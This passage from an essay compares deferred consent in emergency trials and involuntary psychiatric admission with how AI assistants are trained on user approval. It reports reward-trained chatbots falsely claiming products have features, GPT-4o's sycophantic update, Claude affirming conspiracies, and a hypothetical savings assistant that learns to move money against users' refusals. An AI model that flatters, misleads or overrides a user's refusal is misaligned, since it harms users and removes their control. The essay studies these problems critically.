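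In the plasma trial, 90.3% of respondents were glad to have been in the study, 88.2% agreed with being enrolled without consent, and 81.7% agreed with using that procedure for the trial in general. They were more accepting when researchers asked them to imagine that the plasma had saved lives.

The heart-lung machine survey in *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, 2026) is useful because the trial was risky and most of its patients died. At the seven Dutch hospitals surveyed, no representative withdrew consent. Yet when the researchers wrote to people, typically more than four years later, three of the 32 who replied disagreed with how the trial had handled consent. One was a patient who, like every survivor, had given deferred consent. The other two were among eight relatives of patients who had died before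 anyone could ask for consent. So the absence of withdrawals didn't mean that nobody minded. The survey was small, fewer than a third of those eligible replied, and seven of the 32 hadn't been aware of the trial.

Refusals were also rare in the brain-scan study, where five of 291 families (1.7%) refused. This is better evidence than the single withdrawal in CRASH, because the researchers asked families for an answer. But they asked after the scan, when families could refuse only participation in the study.

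*What Parents of Children Who Have Received Emergency Care Think* (Gamble, Nadel and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey sent to 220 families whose children had had meningitis or a related blood infection, of whom only 68 replied. Just three parents rejected such a trial under any circumstances. All 14 who objected to enrolment without an explanation still wanted the doctors to tell them and ask for consent once their child was stable. One parent whose son had recovered wrote, "I would have sued anyone that moved if he had died".

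Twelve of 18 bereaved parents thought that if a child died before doctors could discuss the trial, the doctors should tell the family about it at some point. Only 18 of 49 parents whose children had recovered agreed. Doctors who say nothing to spare grieving parents may therefore be wrong about what most of them want.

Asking first also has problems. Women who signed up for a trial while bleeding heavily after childbirth told researchers that they could have been "signing [their] mortgage away". In a study of intensive care patients, 62% said being asked about research there was stressful. Asking relatives instead can also fail, since Eussen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people deciding for a patient misjudged what the patient wanted about 32% of the time. Even after an hour's wait, a signed consent form may therefore be poor evidence of what the patient wants.

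### What happens to the data

Someone who refuses consent may want researchers to delete her data, and EU law lets her object to its use. But people may be more likely to refuse after a bad outcome, which would bias the remaining data. Suppose 1,000 patients get a drug and 200 die, while 1,000 get a placebo and 150 die. If half of the bereaved families in each group refuse and everyone else agrees, the researchers are left with 100 deaths among 900 patients and 75 among 925. The drug then seems to raise the death rate by 3 percentage points instead of 5.

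Excluding everyone who dies before giving consent would be worse. In the Dutch trial, 57 of the 88 patients at the surveyed hospitals died before anyone could obtain consent. Seventeen of the 88, or 19%, were alive a year later with good brain function. If the researchers had kept only the 31 patients with consent, that figure would have been 55%. Dutch law avoids this by waiving consent when a patient dies before it can be obtained. An AI assistant that judged its forecasts only by the savers who replied could get a similarly misleading result.

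In the studies that asked, most people would let researchers keep the data they had already collected. In one survey, 62% thought researchers should still use data collected before someone refused consent. Two studies also found support for using data from patients who had died.

### When acting first is acceptable

Fitzpatrick and colleagues conclude that deferred consent is most acceptable when the research is low-risk, the treatment has to start quickly and the patient might benefit. In one of their studies, 92% of people were willing to join emergency research if the risks were minimal, but 67% if they were moderate. Patients were also more willing to let doctors go ahead when they understood that a delay could make a treatment less effective.

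The Dutch survey suggests that people judge a treatment's risk against the alternative. The heart-lung machine is highly invasive, but its patients' hearts hadn't restarted with ordinary resuscitation, and most were going to die. This fits a pattern in the review, where people preferred standard care if a proven treatment existed but would try almost anything if there was little else. It may also help explain why the stroke trial met so much more opposition, though both surveys are too small for us to be sure.

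These conditions apply to patients who couldn't answer in time, but Ana can answer and has already refused. Under the EU rule, doctors can't enrol an unconscious patient who they know objected earlier to taking part, however little time they have.

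## Do people who were helped against their will come to agree?

Most patients in emergency trials can't say yes or no in time, but in psychiatry, doctors often admit people who are awake and refusing. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) cites an estimate of 1.2 million involuntary psychiatric admissions a year in the United States. A common defence of involuntary admission is that patients will later agree with it, and several groups of researchers have asked patients afterwards whether they do.

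### The "thank you" theory

Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law and medicine at Harvard, gave this defence its name in a 1975 book. In *Mental Health and Law*, a review of the book, Peele (1976) explains that, under Stone's test, an admission is acceptable if the patient, once rational again, would say, "Thank you for incarcerating and treating me against my will". Stone thought effective treatment had to be assured, since few people would be thankful for confinement alone.

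Stone opposed American courts that wanted to allow involuntary admission only for dangerous people. In 1972, for example, a federal court required Wisconsin to prove an extreme likelihood that the person would do immediate harm. Stone (1981), in *Developments in Law and Psychiatry*, objected that the vast majority of psychotic patients aren't dangerous and still need treatment. He also doubted that psychiatrists could predict danger. According to Peele, he warned that hospitals would release people they could treat and commit people they couldn't.

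In another review of the book, Robitscher quotes a different version of the test, which is whether "a reasonable man" with the patient's illness would give up some freedom in that particular institution for treatment with a known range of results. This is the hypothetical consent of someone other than the patient, so a patient who leaves hospital furious and stays furious could still pass the test. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, a refusal that the patient wasn't competent to make, and a decent institution.

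The law on involuntary admission rests on the assumption that acute illness prevents people from recognising that they need hospital. If so, a patient's refusal is partly a symptom and should fade with the others, which is a reason to expect her thanks later. A doctor therefore has better grounds than Ana's assistant for predicting a change of mind, and the change should come within weeks. That is soon enough for researchers to check the prediction, although they can't easily tell whether a patient has recovered her own judgement or whether the treatment itself produced her agreement.

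### What happened to the people who said no

Early attempts to check whether patients came to agree were weak. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, describe one in which researchers interviewed 75 committed patients and went back to 35 who had objected strongly. Extreme answers tend to become milder the second time anyway, so the improvement in their views may have meant little. In another, researchers saw 60 of 104 patients again at discharge, but patients who had done well were more likely to be among the 60.

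Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 patients, 140 of them involuntary, within two days of their admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. A few weeks after discharge, when no patient was under legal pressure to accept treatment, the researchers interviewed 270 of them (62%) again. Of the 64 who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said that they had needed it. Of the 198 who had said at admission that they did need it, only 9 (5%) now said that they hadn't.

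The 52% is too favourable to the theory, because 41% of the patients who denied needing hospital had entered voluntarily. Among those who denied it and were committed, 61% still thought afterwards that they hadn't needed it. So about 39% of the people the theory is about had come to agree.

Patients who denied both that they needed hospital and that they were mentally ill changed their minds even less often. Only 8 of 23 did (35%), compared with 76% of those who accepted that they were ill. This fits poorly with the law's assumption, because people who can't see that they are ill are the ones whose refusals should disappear with treatment. The numbers are small, though, and some of these patients may have been right. Gardner and colleagues could not identify admissions that were clinical mistakes.

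The researchers also asked patients how much coercion they had felt, how fairly others had treated them and how they felt about the admission. These answers hardly changed between the two interviews. Patients were therefore probably not just in a better mood at the second interview, since that should have improved all their answers. There was also little sign of gratitude. Patients who had felt coerced still resented it, even if they now believed they had needed to be in hospital.

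### Agreement varies by place and can fade

In the largest English study, researchers identified 1,570 people whom 22 hospitals had detained between 2003 and 2005. Half of them (778) agreed to an interview, and the researchers saw 396 of those (51%) again a year after admission. Patients rated their admission from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"), and only 40% gave it more than 5.

That 40% is about 158 people, and nobody knows what the other 1,174 thought after a year. The true figure could range from 10%, if none of them agreed, to 85%, if they all did, though neither extreme is plausible. People who avoid researchers after being detained are probably less satisfied than those who take part, and the researchers suspected that the true figure was below 40%.

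Some of the same researchers ran a similar study at hospitals in 11 European countries. They interviewed 2,326 of the 4,651 eligible patients (50%) at the start, 78% of those again after one month and 69% after three months. They also counted how many of seven legal protections each country offered, such as requiring a court decision or guaranteeing legal support. The table shows the share of patients who thought their admission was more right than wrong.

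| Country | Legal protections (of 7) | At one month | At three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7 | 64% | 70% |
| Slovakia | 5 | 67% | 69% |
| Sweden | 5 | 58% | 46% |
| Bulgaria | 4 | 45% | 58% |
| Czech Republic | 4 | 57% | 68% |
| Spain | 4 | 62% | 66% |
| Italy | 3 | 71% | 86% |
| Poland | 3 | 49% | 61% |
| Lithuania | 3 | 39% | 51% |
| Greece | 2 | 48% | 61% |
| England | 1 | 47% | 54% |

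Many of the differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for diagnosis, symptoms and living situation, so a doctor who wants to forecast agreement needs to know about the hospital as well as the patient. Legal protections could explain the results for Germany, which has the most, and England, which has the fewest, but not for Italy, which has only three and the highest agreement. The study also covered at most five hospitals in each country, which makes it weak evidence about the effect of national laws. How staff treat patients might matter more, but the study didn't measure that.

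Overall, agreement rose from 55% at one month to 63% at three, which fits the idea that refusals fade as acute illness passes. The increase may not last, though. At 20 of the 22 hospitals in the English study, 45% of patients agreed after one month and 50% after three, but across all 22 hospitals, 40% agreed after a year. The people who answered weren't the same each time, so the later drop could partly reflect who dropped out.

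A smaller study in Dublin lost far fewer people to follow-up, interviewing 68 patients (84%) a year after they left hospital. At the start, 72% had said that their involuntary admission was necessary, and 60% said so at the later interview. A third had changed their minds, mostly to a more negative view. If 72% of these 68 people had also said at the start that the admission was necessary, about 15 had turned against it and 7 had come to accept it.

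It isn't clear whether a doctor should trust a patient's early answer or her later one. After a year, a patient has had time to see what the admission did to her work and family, but she may also be ill again. Of the Dublin patients, 43% had returned to hospital within the year, and half of those admissions were involuntary. But a hospital that checked its forecast of agreement only at the start would have counted as successes several people who later withdrew their agreement.

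It also seems hard to predict which patients will come to agree. In the English study, diagnosis and severity of symptoms didn't predict who would agree after a year, though patients' satisfaction with their treatment in the first week did. Patients who lived alone had about twice the odds of thinking their admission justified in that study, but were more likely to think it wrong in the 11-country study.

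These rates also include people who never really refused. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, found that nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. If 40 of 100 detained patients agree a year later and 30 of those 40 agreed from the start, only 10 of the 70 who objected have changed their minds. The forecast rule depends on the rate among people who objected, so Gardner and colleagues' 39% is more useful than the larger studies' averages.

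### Necessary, welcome, permitted

These studies asked patients whether they had needed to be in hospital, or whether their admission was right, justified or necessary. A patient can answer yes without being grateful or giving up her complaint. Later consent in Chwang's sense would require her to give up the complaint.

Shozi, Saloojee and Mashaphu (2023), in *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, measured some of these attitudes separately by interviewing 131 involuntary patients at discharge from two South African hospitals. Almost three-quarters had felt highly coerced. 62% said their stay had been necessary and 58% were relieved about the admission, but only 37% were pleased about it, so at least a quarter thought the stay necessary without being pleased about the admission.

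Patients with good "insight" into their illness were more often relieved. This is weak support for the thank-you theory, because the questionnaire counts saying that the hospital stay was necessary as a sign of insight, so a patient who disagrees with her doctors about this gets a lower score. If doctors treat both her refusal beforehand and her disagreement afterwards as symptoms, nothing she says can count against the admission.

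People with severe eating disorders report similarly mixed attitudes. In *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, many participants said afterwards that inpatient or involuntary care had been necessary, especially to improve their nutrition. They still viewed it negatively overall, partly because they had lost control over their lives.

The patients in a recent Danish study are closest to the ones Stone had in mind, because doctors had admitted them for treatment rather than for being dangerous. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine people with schizophrenia at discharge. None of them thought the admission had been wholly necessary or an act of care. They said they had been angry, stressed or perfectly well, rather than psychotic. Some had improved, but they credited good contact with staff and other patients. Nine interviews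 can't show how common this view is, and these patients might have answered differently a few months later.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, holds that if a reasonable number of patients come to approve, this suggests that doctors were right not to give their refusals too much weight, though it doesn't cancel the refusals. On this view, later agreement is evidence about how reliable such refusals are in general, so it matters how many patients agree. When 39% agree, most of the refusals that doctors set aside came from people who still held to them weeks later.

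### Did the admissions help?

We can't tell from patients' opinions whether an admission did them good. A patient may be thankful for a stay that made her life worse, or resent one that kept her alive. Comparing patients whom doctors admitted with those they released doesn't answer the question either, because doctors tend to admit people who seem sicker.

Emanuel and colleagues found a way around this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A doctor there can hold someone for up to five days if mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others. A doctor must examine the person within two hours of arrival, so whoever is free next usually takes the case. Some doctors admit far more people than others, from 64% of those they examine towards the lenient end to 93% towards the strict end. Whether a patient is admitted therefore depends partly on chance, because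 it depends on which doctor happens to be free.

For example, suppose 1,000 patients see lenient doctors and 1,000 similar patients see strict ones, and the strict doctors admit 290 more people. If the doctors differ in no other way that matters, any difference between the groups must come from those 290 admissions. If seven or eight more people in the strict doctors' group are then charged with violent crimes, that is about 2.6 more people charged for every 100 extra admissions.

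Emanuel and colleagues found an effect of this size using 16,630 examinations between 2014 and 2023. The result applies only to patients whom some doctors would admit and others would release, about 43% of the total.

| Within three months of the examination | If released | If admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |

In these cases, admission seems to have nearly doubled the rates of the two harms it was meant to prevent. The true effects could be much smaller or larger than the estimates in the table, since the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 0.4 to 4.8 extra percentage points for charges and from 0.2 to 1.8 for deaths.

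One likely reason is that a sudden hospital stay disrupts people's lives. Admitted patients earned about $1,100 less in the following quarter, and more of those who hadn't used a homeless shelter in the past year moved into one. Admission didn't lead to more outpatient care or better use of medication. Emanuel and colleagues found little evidence for another possible reason, that drug users lost their tolerance in hospital and then overdosed.

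deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objects that the admitted patients may have done worse because they were more ill to begin with. Among patients whose medical history was available, 45% of those admitted had a serious mental illness, compared with 29% of those released. But the study doesn't compare these two groups. It compares patients who saw stricter and more lenient doctors, so the objection works only if stricter doctors also got sicker patients. deBoer doubts that chance decided who saw which doctor. Emanuel and colleagues checked this and found that patients' recorded characteristics helped predict whether they were admitted, but not how strict their doctor was. They also left out repeat patients, whom hospitals sometimes send back to a doctor they know.

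This is a good answer for recorded characteristics, but it can't rule out differences in unrecorded ones. The method also assumes that the doctor affects later outcomes only by deciding whether to admit. If lenient doctors were also better at calming people down or advising them, some of the apparent harm of admission would be the benefit of seeing a better doctor. No test can exclude this completely, though it helps that different doctors treat the patients once they are admitted.

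The result doesn't cover people so ill that every doctor would admit them, or anyone outside the ages of 18 to 64 at their first examination. In their *Frequently Asked Questions* on the paper, Emanuel and colleagues warn against concluding that all involuntary admissions do more harm than good. The county also admits an unusually large share of the people its doctors examine, perhaps partly because a man with a history of involuntary admission shot several people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Where doctors admit fewer people, the borderline patients may be more ill and may benefit. Emanuel and colleagues agreed that effects almost certainly vary between places when they replied to a reader of *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Liberty Street Economics' summary of the study. They also said they had too few cases to compare different kinds of patients reliably.

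Nobody asked the Allegheny patients whether they came to agree, so the study can't show how agreement relates to benefit. Interviews would have missed the patients who died, but only one or two in a hundred did, so their absence would hardly have changed the rate of agreement. A hospital could therefore report that most of its patients approved while its borderline admissions were causing deaths.

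Patients whose need for admission is borderline may also be less likely to agree later. In the English study, people who were functioning better when doctors admitted them were less likely to think a year later that the admission had been justified. If borderline patients tend to function better than others, the forecast that a patient will come to agree is weakest in the cases where doctors have a real choice.

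The Danish patients thought that support in the community could have prevented their admissions. A planned trial will test one form of support by offering people money to keep taking their medication, in the hope that fewer will need involuntary admission (Stanford, 2025). People can refuse the money, unlike an involuntary admission, although refusing may be hard for someone who has just lost a job.

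## Do AI assistants serve approval now or endorsement later?

Researchers asked the psychiatric patients for their views weeks or months after admission, whereas companies that train AI assistants often ask people for their opinion of an answer as soon as they have read it.

An assistant starts as a model that has learned to predict large amounts of text. Developers then usually train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines. They collect people's judgements of the model's answers and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements. The assistant then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now also train on examples generated from written rules, but human feedback still plays a central part.

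A rating given right after an answer measures how good the answer seems at the time. Suppose two assistants tell Ana about the 4% account. One says it has no drawbacks, and the other warns her that the rate falls to 1% after three months. She might give the first answer five stars and the second three. Four months later she would probably reverse the scores, but nobody asks her to rate the answers again.

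Careful raters can't fully avoid this problem. When Ana rates advice before acting on it, she has to predict how things will turn out, and the advice shapes her prediction. Training on her rating therefore rewards an assistant for making her optimistic, whether or not she has reason to be.

### Rating an answer after seeing the result

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated customer talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy. The method then adds a step to the usual training, in which a language model predicts what the customer would have discovered afterwards, such as whether the television really has an 8K screen. After this step, a judge compares two such conversations and picks the better one. The chatbot gains much less by exaggerating a television's qualities, because it can't change what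 the simulation reveals about them.

They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each task the customer had three options. The chatbot could see all the features of each option, while the customer had to ask about them. The benefit to the customer was 0 if they chose nothing and −1 if their choice lacked the feature they needed. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid. Someone who paid £500 for a suitable television when another suitable one cost £400 would score 0.8.

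When Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their actual benefit fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K screens, when none did. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of them had one.

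The researchers then had 200 people use shopping chatbots of both kinds. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the item.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
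| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People at first gave nearly the same ratings to a chatbot that helped them and one that misled them. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited.

### What a simulation leaves out

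People tested these chatbots, but during training a language model took their place, playing the customer and the judge and simulating the outcomes. This avoids exposing real people to bad advice and waiting months for their verdict, but the result depends on how closely the simulation matches real life.

In these tasks the outcome was easy to simulate, because that mostly meant looking up whether a product had a certain feature. To simulate Ana's next year, a model would have to predict interest rates, whether she will need the money for a flat, and how she will feel about an assistant that moves it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. A chatbot can't use persuasion to get around a mistake in the simulation, but it can still learn the wrong lesson from one. For example, if the simulated year never includes a fee for closing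 an account early, the chatbot gets no credit for warning Ana about the fee.

The simulated customers also never change what they care about. They learn that a television lacks the right screen, but they don't decide that they watch too much television. The method can therefore correct factual mistakes like the one Alfred made about his robot puppy, but it provides no evidence about what Ana will value in a year. Even a perfect simulation of her approval would only predict her eventual endorsement, since the real Ana hasn't judged anything yet.

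Another limitation is that any of the 200 participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect whether a chatbot had wrongly put them off a good purchase. This would matter a lot for savers, because the loss Ana faces comes from leaving her money where it is. Before rating a savings assistant in hindsight, people would need to see what they missed as well as what they got.

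### The update that flattered people

OpenAI ran into the problem of immediate approval on a much larger scale when it updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was overly sycophantic, not only flattering people but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

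OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the new signal.

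OpenAI also relied too heavily on approval when it decided whether to release the update. The automated tests looked good, though none measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it wouldn't help someone like Alice in Carroll and colleagues' example, whose assistant keeps her satisfied by soothing her worries about her health.

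### People who got what they asked for

Ana refuses help that she may later endorse. Sharma and colleagues, a team of four with two members from Anthropic, studied people in nearly the opposite position, who ask an assistant for help that they may later regret. The team used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading individual users' conversations. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation seldom shows what happened afterwards.

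| What might be distorted | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that colleagues are conspiring against the user | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and says the user must leave | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | Claude writes messages to a partner, and the user sends them unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

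The last column includes conversations with moderate potential, so its figure for actions is higher than the one for severe cases. At 100 million conversations a day, even the low rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases. Moderate or severe potential was rare in conversations about software but appeared in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.

The researchers also classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. But when there were signs that users had actually acted or made judgements against their own values, the approval rate was well below average.

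The method partly produces that contrast, which looks like approval turning into regret. The classifier often counted a case because the user said they regretted it, and people who say so are unlikely to give a thumbs up. The direct evidence of regret is what users wrote. In about 50 conversations, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others may have felt the same and never told Claude, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low.

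By contrast, users who had come to believe something false mostly still believed it, even after ending relationships, losing money or confronting supposed conspirators. They also continued to rate their conversations more favourably than average. An assistant trained on their views after these consequences would have learned to keep behaving the same way. These users resemble Bob, who approved of the conspiracy theories once he had come to believe them.

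In its summary of the study, Anthropic stresses that users sought these answers from Claude, with questions such as "what should I do?", and usually accepted them with little resistance. They had agreed to the advice, at least, so asking for consent more often wouldn't have solved the problem. Not every such user is worse off, either. Someone who finds it hard to write to an ex-husband may be glad a year later that Claude wrote the message. Sharma and colleagues accept that people sometimes have good reasons to defer to others, and that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to do so.

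The researchers also tested whether training passes on users' preference for disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model to select among them. The preference model had been trained in Anthropic's usual way to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. When it selected from more replies, the share of disempowering selections changed little. So the preference model didn't reproduce the preference seen in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it did little to counteract it. This is weaker evidence than the ratings because the prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy.

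Among other remedies, Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users from time to time. A check-in could identify the person who regrets a message, but it would probably miss the person who still believes in the conspiracy unless the assistant asked about the evidence as well as satisfaction.

### Would they say the same tomorrow?

An assistant that serves people's later views also needs those views to be stable enough to follow. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how stable people's moral choices are. They showed people pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked who should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in traits such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 pairs, and six pairs came up twice in every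 session. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers least when almost every feature favoured the same patient, and more often when four features favoured each patient. Some of these changes happened within a single session, when people had little time to develop new moral views.

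Suppose 1,000 savers have told their assistants to leave their money alone, and a year later 100 of them have changed their minds. If everyone has a 15% chance of giving an answer that doesn't match their settled view, 85 of the 100 will say they now approve, as will 135 of the 900 who haven't changed. The assistants will count 220 people as having come to agree, though 135 of them haven't changed their minds. People may answer more consistently about savings than about kidneys, but a single "yes" a year later is still weaker evidence of endorsement than it looks. Asking again on another day would help.

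Many people's answers changed in a consistent direction, as they gradually relied on fewer features and gave more weight to the one they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an assistant should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired of comparing eight features, in which case their earlier answers were the more considered ones. Another group kept changing the weight they gave each feature, perhaps because they were answering carelessly or still forming a view.

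The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers conclude that developers also need to know people's reasons. This makes it harder to justify simply replacing an earlier view with a later one. A later view deserves more weight if the person has learned or thought more in the meantime, which may not have happened.

The shifts also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small model on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. For the least steady group, errors mostly grew as more questions passed after the training. The study lasted only two weeks, so it doesn't show how far people's views drift over the year that Ana's assistant is considering. Most of the 1,410 people who started the study aren't in these results, because they dropped out or failed attention checks.

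### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Both ask for more than pleasing the user.

Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests "to their long-term detriment". It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people go back to because the friend does them good. The passage closest to eventual endorsement is about reliance, which is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just supply it, but someone who has said they want to become a better programmer may need a different kind of help.

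Claude usually can't wait for the person to reflect, so it has to predict what they would endorse. This prediction has the problems that Ronald Dworkin and Enoch raised about hypothetical agreement. But the person has asked for help in both cases, and the prediction affects only what form the help takes.

The constitution is more cautious about going beyond what people say. It gives users the right to make decisions about their own lives. It also tells Claude not to assume too much about what someone "really" wants, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. For example, if Claude is fixing one bug and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

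In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to balance a user's autonomy and wellbeing without strictly ranking them, and they repeatedly warn it against being paternalistic. The constitution therefore doesn't specify exactly how much a user's long-term interest may count against her stated wish. In its examples of these two considerations, though, Claude voices a concern or adjusts how it helps, and the user still makes the decision.

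OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. The new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Users direct the model's work within limits that OpenAI and each application's developers set.

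The revision also tells models to use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people intend. This could help an assistant discover that Ana avoids interest for religious reasons, but it could also lead the assistant to give more weight to its own picture of her than to what she says. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement for situations that their instructions "don't explicitly address", but Ana's instruction does address her situation.

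OpenAI was more direct about deferring in an explanation of the Spec that predates this revision. It wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow a chain of command that includes the user's instructions, even when some people would disagree with the result. This reasoning probably still applies, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

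The two companies differ in emphasis. Anthropic wants Claude to care about a user's long-term flourishing, but limits that care by requiring respect for her choices. OpenAI starts from what the user intends and describes much of the model's concern for her as helping her decide well. But an assistant that followed either document would leave Ana's £10,000 where it is and tell her what she is missing.

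Real assistants may not behave this way. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of the spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### Advising for later endorsement, and acting for it

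Suppose a developer trains a savings assistant on ratings that people give a year later, and lets it move money during training. All the savers have told it to leave their accounts alone. If it moves their money anyway, 70% will be pleased and give it 5 out of 5, while 30% will be angry and give it 1, for an average of 3.8. If it obeys, everyone will give it 3. The assistant will therefore learn to move everyone's money, including the money of those who will be angry.

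Nobody has flattered or misled these savers, and their ratings are honest and well informed. But the ratings measure how people feel about the result, not whether the assistant had permission. Some savers may mark the assistant down for ignoring them, which makes disobedience less rewarding, but enough extra interest would make up for that. Training on these ratings would in effect teach the assistant the benefit rule, with satisfaction a year later as its measure of benefit.

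Liang and colleagues' chatbots could only answer questions, and the customer decided what to buy, so this choice never arose. The results are good evidence that hindsight improves advice, but they don't support acting against a refusal.

Later endorsement is still a sensible target for things an assistant is already allowed to do. It can guide which facts the assistant puts first, whether it mentions that a rate will fall, and how it explains inflation. An assistant trained this way would probably send Ana a more useful message than one trained to get a quick thumbs up. If she reads that message and still says no, the assistant doesn't have her permission to move her money, even if it has good reason to expect that she will think differently in a year.

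## Can an assistant be built to act only with consent?

The 2019 essay that described the two golems also sketched an assistant that would leave Ana's money alone for as long as she refused. A common plan for a helpful AI system is to have it work out what people value and then bring about as much of that as it can. The essay's author wanted an assistant that helps more in the way people help each other. The household robot in the sketch takes an action only when it is confident that its owner wants it to and understands the consequences.

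### A robot with an instruction booklet

Suppose someone buys this robot and stands it in her kitchen. The robot needs no further permission to stand there, because she put it there. It does need permission to watch her, since she may not want a machine observing her at breakfast, but it has to watch her to find out what she agrees to. The author addresses this with a prominent warning on the packaging, which makes it likely that she knows about the watching and accepts it. If the robot later infers that she doesn't, it may shut itself off.

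The robot then waits until it is confident that she has read the whole instruction booklet, which explains how it works, before taking commands. But she may not have agreed to questions about her commands either, so the booklet recommends that she first give the robot permission to discuss them. With that permission, it can ask what "tidy the study" covers and warn her that it would throw out the newspapers on the floor. Without permission, the robot will often do nothing and won't explain why.

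Another recommended command invites the robot to discuss how it and its user can work together. It may then ask what she likes and where she struggles, and suggest ways to help. It will probably also ask whether it should stay this forthcoming afterwards. The command fixes the main weakness of the request rule, because after one general invitation from Ana, her assistant could bring up the 4% account itself.

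The invitation doesn't allow the robot to pry. The most informative questions might be about the owner's marriage or her drinking, but she only agreed to talk about chores. Even asking whether a subject is off limits can be intrusive, so the robot may have to wait until she raises it. It also has to be careful about what it infers, because people give away secrets by accident. The author isn't sure whether the robot may gently encourage her to open up, as people often do in conversation. Perhaps she should expect that, and a warning in the booklet would make it part of what she agrees to.

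This depends heavily on the packaging and the booklet, but most people have accepted terms they never read. The robot is supposed to check that its owner has understood. If a manufacturer replaced that check with a box to tick, the robot would have very little evidence that its owner had consented to anything in the booklet.

### Cream in the coffee

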